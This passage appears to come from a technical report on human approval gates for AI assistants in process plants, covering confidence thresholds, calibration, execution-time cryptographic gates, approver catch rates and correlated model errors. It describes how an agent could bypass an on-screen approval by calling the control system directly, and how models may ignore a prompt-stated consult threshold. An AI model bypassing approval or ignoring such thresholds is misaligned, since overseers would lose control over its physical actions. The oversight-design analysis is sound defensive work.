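It makes sense to require human approval when the classifier and the language model disagree, since disagreement can reveal an error that a single confident score would hide. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the language model receives the classifier's answer before giving its own. Taking the higher of the two scores also makes the threshold easier to pass. Every disagreement goes to a person, even if the classifier's confidence is 95% and the language model's is 60%.

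The article gives no values for θ or Δ. It is also inconsistent about calibration: the rule's formula uses calibrated scores, but the workflow description has the original score calibrated only after the rule has chosen a diagnosis. The order matters because calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.188 to 0.041. A threshold applied to uncalibrated scores lets through more recommendations than its designers intended.

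On the test data, the classifier alone was right in 67.1% of cases and the combined system in 95.7%. The article describes its 2,100 samples as coming from a real industrial environment in one place and as simulated in another, so the result doesn't yet show how well the system would perform in a plant. Its figures on the trade-off between errors and coverage are unusable because they contradict the article's own definitions. Under those definitions, the areas under the risk-coverage and accuracy-coverage curves must add up to 1, but the values listed for the calibrated system, 0.098 and 0.992, add up to 1.09.

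### A defect classifier with a threshold of 0.90

The second design, *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026), classifies photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, such as scratches and rolled-in scale. The paper reports the threshold and what happened to every case. The confidence score is uncalibrated and comes from MobileNetV3-Large, a small neural network that classifies images. A language model only writes up the result, and software substitutes a standard report if the text does not match the recorded decision. The trial therefore tested gating only on an image classifier, so a plant cannot use it to judge gating on a language model's diagnoses.

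A person reviews every image that scores below 0.90 or whose two most likely defects score less than 0.10 apart. The rest go straight to a decision to accept, rework or reject the steel, depending on the kind of defect. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose both limits by judgement while building the prototype. The results for the 270 test images were as follows.

| Score | Images | Wrong | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
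| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | approval |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | approval |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 0 | pass |

The threshold sent 237 of 270 images for human review, including both that the classifier got wrong. At $50 a review, that would be nearly $6,000 per error caught. The classifier got all 223 images in the middle band right, but their average score was only about 0.80. Its scores were too low, whereas language models' scores are usually too high. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with 14 reviews. Two errors are too few to justify choosing 0.60, but the uncalibrated scores clearly led to many unnecessary reviews.

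The second limit, a minimum gap between the top two probabilities, could not have affected any result. The six probabilities add up to 1, so if an image's top score is at least 0.90, the runner-up has at most 0.10 and the gap is at least 0.80. A required gap matters only when the main threshold is much lower. The design also applies the 0.90 threshold to all three decisions, although wrongly accepting a sheet of steel and wrongly scrapping one are unlikely to cost the same.

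The answers for all 33 images that passed the threshold were correct. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya report a 95% confidence interval of 89.43% to 100% for this accuracy, so the true error rate could be above 10%. To support the 0.996 accuracy needed for a $20,000 decision, they would have needed about 25 times as many images, with no errors.

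## How forced human approval works and how often people catch errors

Requiring human approval for a recommendation helps only if the software holds the action until a person approves it and that person notices when the recommendation is wrong.

### Which actions wait for a person

Under the simplest rule, a person must approve every action regardless of its confidence score, so an error scored 0.98 gets the same review as one scored 0.5. This rule also creates the most work, and most of that work is accepting sound advice. In the hypothetical month of 1,000 recommendations, an approver would see about ten good ones for every bad one.

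Sending only low-scoring recommendations for approval raises the error rate among those reviewed to one in five, but approvers never see high-scoring errors.

A plant can also decide which actions need approval based on their consequences. Engineers list in advance the actions that could injure someone, damage equipment or stop production, and a person has to approve these whatever their score. The main advantage of the list is that it does not depend on the model. But somebody has to foresee which actions belong on it, and it can miss a series of small changes. Ten set-point changes of 1% each add up to about 10%, although none looks serious on its own. Combining the list with a threshold covers more cases, as two actions from the pump incident show.

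| A person must approve | Stop the pump (score 0.9) | Read the suction gauge (score 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | waits | waits |
| Scores below 0.8 | passes | waits |
| Grave actions | waits | passes |
| Grave actions and scores below 0.8 | waits | waits |

In the last row, a gauge reading is held back even though it hardly needs a review, so a plant might exempt harmless actions by name. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on the supervision of AI agents, similarly recommends reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and letting software check the rest.

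Forced approval blocks an action until somebody approves it, whereas a right of veto lets the action go ahead unless somebody objects in time. Suppose operators open only 60% of the recommendations before they would take effect, and catch 70% of the errors they examine. A veto then stops 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the errors. Forced approval also blocks the unopened recommendations, but this causes delays. A veto may be good enough for a change that the operator can easily reverse, such as running a cooling fan slightly faster, but it is a poor safeguard against dismantling a healthy pump.

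### A block at the point of execution

An approval button protects the plant only if nothing can act without it. Often, one program handles the approval and another has the power to act. The operator clicks "approve" in the assistant's window, but the assistant's own software account holds the credential, the password or digital key that the control system requires before it accepts a command. A programming error, or an agent that calls the control system directly, can then start an action such as stopping a pump without approval. The log will show that nobody clicked "approve", but only after the action has happened.

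Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, move the check to the moment of execution. They designed their system for software and office work, for example an AI agent that wants to merge its code into a product. One small program, the adapter, holds the credential, and the agent does not. When a person decides, the system writes a record to a ledger that accepts additions but no changes. The record contains the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's identity and authorisation, the decision, the time, and the version of the approval rules in force. Before the adapter acts, it checks four conditions:

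1. The path that the workflow actually took contains an approval of the right type. An approval on some other path does not count.
2. The reviewer decided under the same rules, and with the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the request began.
3. The action is exactly the one that the reviewer approved. The adapter compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the content of the action that change if anyone alters it.
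4. If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an exemption, the conditions for doing so hold. The earlier reviewer's authorisation must still be valid, for instance.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. Suppose an operator approves "stop pump A" and a later step in the software changes the command to "stop pump B". An on-screen approval button alone would let the change through, but the adapter would block it because the hashes would no longer match. The adapter can also use each decision only once, and it labels repeated attempts so the receiving system can recognise them. Without this label, a network fault could cause the system to apply an approved 2 °C set point increase twice.

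The team tested the record-keeping on 271,035 past decisions from public collections: 33,056 code reviews, 236,532 machine translations edited by people, and 1,447 writing suggestions. Where the data included the approved text or code, the system reproduced its hash every time. In a separate test on 999 artificial workflow plans, it accepted all the sound ones and rejected all those with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. These tests show that the records can be built and checked, but not that the block is hard to bypass, because nobody attacked the adapter or tried to steal its credential, and none of the data came from a plant.

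The team tried a rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review if they passed some automatic checks. In about 63% of the newly exempted cases, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's original decision. Some of the reviewers' changes were stylistic, so this is not an error rate. Still, an exemption that seems safe can cover many cases in which people used to intervene. A plant can check for this beforehand by running the exemption on past approvals.

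Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski describe a factory prototype of the block in Applied Sciences. A language-model agent proposes actions on machines, and a cryptographic gate stops every physical action until a person authorises it. The agent draws its technical data from the Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital description of equipment. It can act only through a fixed set of commands, within limits that the PLC checks. This check would block an impossible setting even if a careless operator had approved it.

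The prototype ran two scripted scenarios in a laboratory, once each. In the maintenance scenario, the software took 1.7 seconds and the whole process, including approval, took 14.9 seconds. In the scheduling scenario, the figures were about 15 and 62 seconds. Graul and colleagues compare these totals with expert estimates of about 8 minutes and 25 to 40 minutes for the manual work, but only as a sign of feasibility. Subtracting the software's time leaves about 13 seconds for approving the maintenance action and 47 for approving the schedule. Thirteen seconds is enough to read a sentence and sign, but hardly enough to open a pressure trend and compare it with a pump curve, so a careful approver might use up part of the time saved.

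A signature establishes who approved what. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note about their own design, a valid record does not make the decision correct. In a plant, unlike in a code review, the process also keeps changing while the request waits. An operator may approve a lower cooling flow at noon, and by half past twelve the reactor may be 10 °C hotter, even though the command and its hash are the same. The adapter in a plant should therefore also read the live measurements that the recommendation depends on and cancel the approval if they have changed too much.

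### When nobody answers in time

An unanswered request should expire without the action going ahead. Treating silence as consent after ten minutes would reduce forced approval to a veto when operators are busiest. Before the request expires, the software should pass it to a second authorised person and show on the operator's screen that a decision is outstanding. If the problem persists, the assistant should make a new recommendation from current data.

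The deadline for approval depends on how quickly the process changes. In Honeywell's pilots, warnings reportedly came 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, so an approver in such a case has only a few minutes to think. A gradual loss of flow through a partly blocked filter may leave hours.

For some faults, doing nothing is also unsafe. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, cooling water failed and the reactor threatened to overheat. The control-room operator could not repair the fault and had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field fixed it. If an assistant's advice on how to do this sat in a queue, the rising temperature would do damage in the meantime.

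A plant therefore should not make urgent protection depend on an approval or a language model. If the reactor must shut down above a certain temperature, the safety instrumented system should shut it down without waiting for approval. For slower problems, operators need a written procedure that works without the assistant, and the expired approval request should refer them to it.

### What official texts require

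In December 2025, CISA and eight other cyber agencies from seven countries published voluntary joint guidance. The agencies hold that people remain responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use, and distinguish passive AI systems, which only advise, from active ones. For passive systems, they suggest feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing change management, the procedure by which engineers review and sign off modifications. This is sensible because such procedures usually require a stated reason and a competent reviewer.

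The agencies are more cautious about active systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene. Safety thresholds, a change in the plant's state or the output of an alternative sensor can trigger these interventions. The alternative sensor can do so even when the model's confidence is high.

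Under the guidance, plants should also plan for failure by setting performance levels below which they fall back on systems without AI, and by working out in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. They should log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. They should also know how many false positives to expect and how that number compares with the number of real events, because users learn to dismiss warnings from a system that raises nine false alarms for every real fault.

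Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is binding only for systems that the act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine suggests, so having a person present is not enough to comply.

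Many plant assistants fall outside this class. The class includes safety components used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes AI safety components of certain products that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. An assistant that answers questions about cleaning cycles in a beverage plant would probably not qualify, while one that helps protect a gas network might.

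The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company that plans around any of these dates should check the amended text first.

Neither Article 14 nor the agencies' advice on oversight sets a minimum share of errors that approvers must catch. A plant could follow both even if its approvers miss most errors.

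### How often people caught a coding agent's errors

The most detailed recent measurement comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python functions. Each person received six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a defect that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in two. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples, question the agent and edit the result before handing it over.

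They corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The number of tasks that reached each step shows that idleness did not cause most of the misses.

| Step reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All | 71 |
| Some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Defect recognised from that evidence | 30 |
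| Defect corrected after that | 26 |

Two more defects were found through a general check and a reading of the code, bringing the total to 28. An approver in a plant only has to recognise an error to reject it. By that standard, the catch rate would be 32 of 71, or 45%.

The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking the right thing. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. In the pump incident, confirming the drop in flow would be equally useless, because only checking the discharge pressure would test the diagnosis.

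Participants were usually confident in their results even when they had missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%). Time spent was a better sign of whether they had missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved about 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a plant should choose approvers who know pumps over those who know the AI software, although the beginner and advanced groups were small.

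After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks exposed the defect and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is still encouraging because a plant can give its approvers the same feedback once a crew has opened the machine.

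These numbers may not carry over directly to a control room. The participants worked on small tasks with nothing at stake, as one of them said, and an engineer who could wreck a compressor would presumably look harder. In another respect the experiment was easier than a plant, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third a visible one. The catch rate also ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers inserted. The 39% figure is best treated as a reason to doubt an assumed catch rate of 70% or 90%, not as an estimate for any particular plant.

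### Automation bias and rare errors

Mitchell and colleagues bring together several habits described in automation research that would explain such misses. Besides automation bias, these include anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, and complacency, which sets in when a system has worked well for a long time. An approval screen that opens with "Diagnosis: worn pump, confidence 0.78" invites all of these, because the operator reads the conclusion first and then looks for reasons to accept it.

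People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In laboratory experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable. Still, if one correct task can make people check less carefully, a run of fifty is unlikely to make them more careful.

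Oversight can also weaken over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a machine does, the less practice people get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their paper reviews other people's research, much of it on writing and programming, and contains no new measurements. The mechanism is still plausible for a plant, because an operator who has approved the assistant's diagnoses for three years has made few of their own.

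### Operators and alarms

Process engineers have long had to decide how far to trust a human response, because they count on operators to react to alarms. Layer-of-protection analysis puts a number on it. An analyst estimates how often a dangerous sequence would start and multiplies this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails:

f = f₀ × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose a cooling failure occurs once in ten years, so its frequency, f₀, is 0.1 a year. Analysts commonly assume that a trained operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. If the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

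The operator earns this credit only if the alarm is independent of whatever caused the problem, its meaning is clear, the right action is written down and practised, and there is time to carry it out. Approving a recommendation meets few of these conditions. An alarm signals that something is wrong, whereas a hallucinated diagnosis looks like good advice and the operator has to find the fault in it. The approver has also just read the model's conclusion, so their judgment is not independent of it. Counting an approval as a safeguard that fails one time in ten assumes that approvers catch 90% of errors. If they caught 39%, as in the coding experiment, the failure probability would be 0.61 and the accident rate in the example would be about six times as high.

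The effect on the invented month is just as large. Approvers there saw 80 errors, and another 12 passed without approval.

| Catch rate | Errors that approvers miss | All errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.39 | about 48 | about 60 |

The factor of ten is a planning convention, and a well-run plant may do better or worse. The formaldehyde experiment suggests how one could find out. Amazu and colleagues divided their participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group worked with an ordinary alarm system. The second had an alarm list without non-critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI decision support system. The team graded performance partly by ranking participants against one another and counted the fastest quarter as optimal, so those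 grades cannot be converted into a catch rate.

Their idea of predicting a correct response from data that a control system can record anyway is more useful here. The logs show how long an operator took to react, which process displays and procedures they opened, and which alarms they acknowledged or silenced. Some of these measures helped predict whether the response was correct. For approvals, a plant could log whether the operator opened the discharge-pressure trend before accepting "worn pump". An operator who didn't open it may still have known the pressure from another screen, but a hundred such approvals in a row would be a reason to talk to the operator.

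### Easier to use, but no more accurate

Vendors may hope that a conversational assistant will make reviewing easier. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested a related question with 134 industrial decision-makers. Each participant completed three tasks of rising difficulty using either a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older model, or a dashboard of charts and filters. Both tools gave access to the same synthetic factory data.

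People found the chatbot less demanding than the dashboard, but their decisions were not reliably better. The average accuracy score was 0.756 with the chatbot and 0.730 with the dashboard, a difference that chance could explain. On the easiest task, chatbot users scored 0.933, compared with 0.857 for dashboard users, and finished about 37 seconds faster. On the hardest task, chatbot users scored 0.470, compared with 0.502, and were no faster, but they still reported less effort. An approver who judges the quality of a review by how hard it felt would therefore be misled on difficult cases.

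The experiment did not plant false answers, so it did not measure how often people catch errors. The participants came from industry, but they worked online and not in a plant. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking with another analytical tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a graphical overview and evidence that the user can verify. For the pump, that means showing the flow and pressure trends beside the diagnosis, without the approver having to ask for them.

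The catch rates come from tests of programmers in a laboratory, students at a simulator and office workers online, and from a rule of thumb. None of these figures was measured on approvals in an operating plant.

### Workload and approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests start accepting them without close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues report it among users of AI agents, who have to confirm one step after another. If most requests are sound, accepting them quickly saves time and nearly always turns out well, so nothing discourages the habit until someone approves an error.

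Alarm management guidance in the process industries commonly treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator over the long run, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. A thousand recommendations in a month average one every 43 minutes, which is well within the long-run limit, but an approval takes more thought than most alarms, and requests arrive in clusters. If a blocked filter sets off forty recommendations in a four-hour afternoon, one arrives every six minutes. Properly checking all forty at ten minutes each, roughly what the successful programmers needed, would take nearly seven hours, and the operator would also have ordinary alarms to handle.

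Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work for one person. Reviewing only the 400 below the confidence threshold takes 67 hours. If a manager requires approval of every recommendation without adding staff, reviewers have to spend less time on each one.

Whether reviewing everything is worth it depends on how much the catch rate falls. Call the catch rate c₁ when people review only the 400 low-scoring recommendations, and c₂ when they review all 1,000. With the threshold, 92 − 80c₁ errors get through. Without it, 92 − 92c₂ do. Reviewing everything is therefore safer only if

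c₂ > (80/92) c₁ ≈ 0.87 c₁

With c₁ at 0.7, the limit is about 0.61. If the longer queue pushes the catch rate below that, checking more recommendations lets more errors through. A fall from 0.70 to 0.61 is quite possible, because the 600 additional recommendations contain only 12 errors, which lowers the share of errors in the queue from 20% to 9%. In the coding experiment, much smaller changes in circumstances went along with larger differences. A plant with enough reviewers and regular breaks might stay above the limit, but it has to measure the catch rate to know.

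Grouping related recommendations helps. The forty recommendations from one blocked filter all concern the same event, so the software can present them as a single case with one set of trends. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks, limiting session length and splitting long watches between several reviewers. These measures have the advantage of not relying on people to notice their own fatigue.

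Fatigue can also corrupt the data that a plant uses to set its threshold, because a tired reviewer may approve a wrong diagnosis. If engineers count approved recommendations as correct when they calibrate the scores, careless approvals make the assistant look more reliable and seem to justify a lower threshold. Engineers should judge recommendations only by outcomes, such as what the crew found in the pump.

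### Does approval only shift the blame?

Critics often say that forced approval protects the company more than the plant, because when an error gets through, the operator who accepted it is named in the record. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that having a person give final confirmation does not by itself create meaningful responsibility, since people can approve work they do not understand well enough to judge. The criticism is fair wherever approvers lack the evidence, time or authority to refuse, and an unalterable ledger would make the unfairness worse by recording their approval so precisely.

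An investigator can also use the same ledger to clear the operator. If it stores what the screen displayed, the investigator can check whether the operator could see the discharge pressure. If not, whoever designed the screen is at fault. For that reason alone, operators should insist that the record include the evidence as well as the signature.

Several changes to the approval screen could make it realistic for operators to refuse a diagnosis. One is to show the evidence against it. For the pump, ordinary software can calculate from the two curves that wear would give 4.2 bar, and show this beside the measured 5.2 bar. The coding experiment supports this idea, since participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had revealing evidence. But they had thought of the right test themselves, so the share might be lower for operators who are simply given the evidence. Long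 explanations are a poor substitute. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase unjustified trust, as a fluent account of why impellers wear would.

Another change is to ask for the operator's own diagnosis first. The screen shows the trends and a list of possible causes, and the assistant's answer appears only after the operator picks one, so it can't anchor the operator's choice. If the operator chose "blockage" and the assistant wrote "wear", the disagreement is a reason to check the pipe. The method also keeps diagnostic skills in use. It takes time and people may dislike it, drawbacks that Mitchell and colleagues concede for measures against overreliance in general. It therefore suits high-stakes actions better than routine ones. In a lighter version, the operator answers one question before the approval goes through, such as which reading would show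 the diagnosis to be wrong.

None of this helps an operator who gets into trouble for refusing. If a supervisor complains about every hour of delay, accepting is the safe choice for the approver whatever the screen shows. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that approvers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop productivity targets that penalise scrutiny. A plant could also record how often approvers reject good advice, without punishing them for it, because an approver who never rejects good advice is probably not rejecting enough.

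A plant can measure its own catch rate by having engineers mix known wrong recommendations into the queue and using software to count how many the approvers reject. The block at execution must stop these recommendations from being carried out even if someone approves them. The errors also have to be convincing, because obvious ones, such as a diagnosis that blames a pump the plant does not have, will inflate the catch rate. A diagnosis that fits the flow readings but contradicts the pressure readings is a better test. Past incidents with known causes are a good source of such errors.

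The main risk is that employees see the seeded errors as a trap. Managers could use the results to rank staff, who would then concentrate on spotting the seeded errors. Reporting the catch rate for a whole shift reduces this risk. A low rate should lead to a break, more training or a better screen.

The number of seeded errors limits how precisely a plant can measure its approvers' catch rate. If approvers catch 35 of 50, the measured rate is 0.70, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.57 and 0.83. Distinguishing a catch rate of 0.70 from the limit of 0.61 takes about 100 seeded errors. A plant with 400 approvals a month would need five months to reach that number if it seeded one error for every twenty genuine requests.

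## What gets through when the threshold is too low or the confidence is wrong

A wrong recommendation can get past a confidence threshold and forced approval in two ways. An unseen error scores above the threshold, so nobody has to check it. A missed error goes to an approver, who accepts it. The number of wrong actions is therefore

E = U + (1 − c)R

where U is the number of wrong recommendations that pass the threshold, R the number that go to approval, and c the approvers' catch rate. In the invented month of 1,000 recommendations, with a threshold of 0.95 and a catch rate of 0.7, U is 12 and R is 80, which gives 36 wrong actions.

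### A threshold that is too low

Suppose the plant lowers the threshold to save work. The scores are still perfectly calibrated and the approvers are just as good.

| Threshold | Reviews | Unseen errors | Missed errors | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 37 | 16.5 | 53.5 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 67 | 7.5 | 74.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 avoids 250 reviews, which saves $12,500 at $50 each, but lets through 17.5 more errors. The change is worth it only if the average error costs less than about $714.

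Lowering the threshold also means that approvers review a smaller share of the errors. An approver has accepted two thirds of the wrong actions at 0.95, whereas nine tenths of the wrong actions at 0.60 go through without review. A manager who counts only the errors that approvers accepted would see a fall from 24 to 7.5 and think the plant had become safer.

### Scores that are too high

Now keep the threshold at 0.95 and leave every score as it was, but make the assistant less accurate than its scores suggest.

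| Score | True accuracy | Recommendations | Wrong | Route | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 600 | 60 | pass | 60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 250 | 50 | approval | 15 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 100 | 45 | approval | 13.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 50 | 30 | approval | 9 |
| All | | 1,000 | 185 | | 97.5 |

Wrong recommendations doubled, from 92 to 185, but wrong actions nearly tripled because errors grew fivefold in the top confidence band, which nobody has to check.

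Better approval can reduce only the 37.5 errors that approvers miss. A catch rate of 0.9 would leave 72.5 wrong actions, and a perfect approver would still leave 60.

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 doesn't help either, because no recommendation scores between 0.90 and 0.98. With a threshold above 0.98, people have to review everything. If they still caught 70% of errors, 55.5 would get through, more than the 36 in the calibrated month, and their catch rate would probably fall as the queue grew. Full review would still let fewer errors through than the 0.95 threshold as long as reviewers caught more than 47% of them. In the calibrated month, they would have to catch more than 61%. Full review is therefore more likely to reduce missed errors when the scores are too high, but the plant has to know that they are.

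### When a higher threshold does not remove errors

Raising the threshold helps only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. In Cacioli's tests of 20 models, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 92.7% on all tasks to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy did not improve when Cacioli kept only the more confident half of its answers. DeepSeek-R1's confidence scores tended to be higher on wrong answers, so its accuracy fell from 85.3% on all tasks to 55.1% on its most confident 30% and 11.3% on its most confident 10%.

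A threshold can work well when engineers train the score for the job. *UBMF* (2025) describes a fault classifier for bearings and gearboxes, with a separate program that decides which cases to pass. On five tasks where the classifier was right less than 70% of the time, accuracy among the passed cases was 68% to 75% at a threshold of 0.7, 81% to 84% at 0.8 and 88% to 94% at 0.9. The result shows that a threshold of 0.9 can give roughly 90% accuracy among passed cases, though this classifier is not a language model.

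It need not, however. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, shows that filtering by confidence does not in general bound the rate of hallucinations. The bound in question is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of a bad event:

P(H = 1 | A = 1) ≤ ε

H = 1 means that an answer is hallucinated, A = 1 means that the system accepts it, and ε is the highest tolerable hallucination rate. The proof is a counterexample, much like the invented Assistant B, in which a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers and gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. If the filter accepts them, 10% of the accepted answers are hallucinated, which breaks any limit below 10%. This happens even if the shared score is 0.9 and therefore perfectly calibrated. Mohandas writes that any confidence rule would accept all the answers, but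 a threshold above 0.9 would block them all.

Methods such as KnowNo, a system for robots that ask for help, derive guarantees from labelled cases. The result doesn't contradict those guarantees. In the counterexample, a sound method of this kind with a 5% limit would have to block everything.

Mohandas proposes to sample many answers to the same question, let a verifier mark each one, and reply only once the error rate is demonstrably below the limit. After n answers, the margin added to the observed error rate is

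r = √(ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance of a false guarantee. The experiments used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with δ at 5% and a limit of 40%, far too loose for a plant. The reported effort also doesn't fit the formula, which requires at least 17 error-free answers before a question can pass, whereas the average for easy questions was 9.3. For a limit of 2%, the formula requires about 7,900 error-free answers to a single question. The method also needs a verifier that can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and a plant that had one could use it directly.

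### Repeated answers that agree on the same mistake

Some systems, including the one in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, base their confidence score on how well repeated answers agree. Agreement is strong evidence if the errors in those answers are independent. The models that Kim tested on a simulated chemical plant were wrong in about 35% of runs. If ten answers each had an independent 35% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about once in 36,000 cases. But if the model repeated any misreading of the evidence in all ten answers, all ten would be wrong in about 35% of cases.

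Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected a model's most probable answer to each question and 15 randomly sampled ones, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or worse. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The models are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

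These errors limit how far a threshold can lower the error rate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and medical questions. With Qwen3 4B, many right and many wrong trivia answers had an entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate below 15% without blocking nearly all the answers. A threshold chosen for a stricter target left the actual error rate well above that target.

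The team's remedy was a small program that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer will be right. Combining it with entropy lowered the floor but did not reliably help on the hardest set of medical questions. The program needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

A plant could also ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The 9.6% and 87% figures differ partly because a multiple-choice question offers few wrong options, and because Tan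 and colleagues counted only errors that the second model also repeated every time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten are worth about three and a half independent judges. A second model from another company is therefore a useful check, but its agreement doesn't prove a diagnosis, especially one like pump wear, which every model has learned about from the same kind of maintenance text.

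### Decisions that do not follow the stated confidence

Some designers let the model decide when to consult the operator, with an instruction such as "consult the operator unless you are at least 95% sure". The threshold is then only a sentence in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. If the assistant in the overconfident month ignored it and consulted nobody, no operator would see any of the 185 errors.

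*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that explicitly telling models to use their stated confidence barely changed how often they declined to answer. All ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, when the researchers applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence outside the model. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 at high penalties for wrong answers, on a scale where declining every question earns 0. All ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was much too high.

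Small models can appear to obey a threshold when they are only reacting to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models barely reacted to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability of being right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. An engineer whose assistant often declines should therefore change the threshold and check that the assistant's behaviour changes too.

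Larger models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B declined to answer more often when its confidence was lower and when the instructed threshold was higher. However, its confidence had too little influence on the decision. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

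### Abnormal operation

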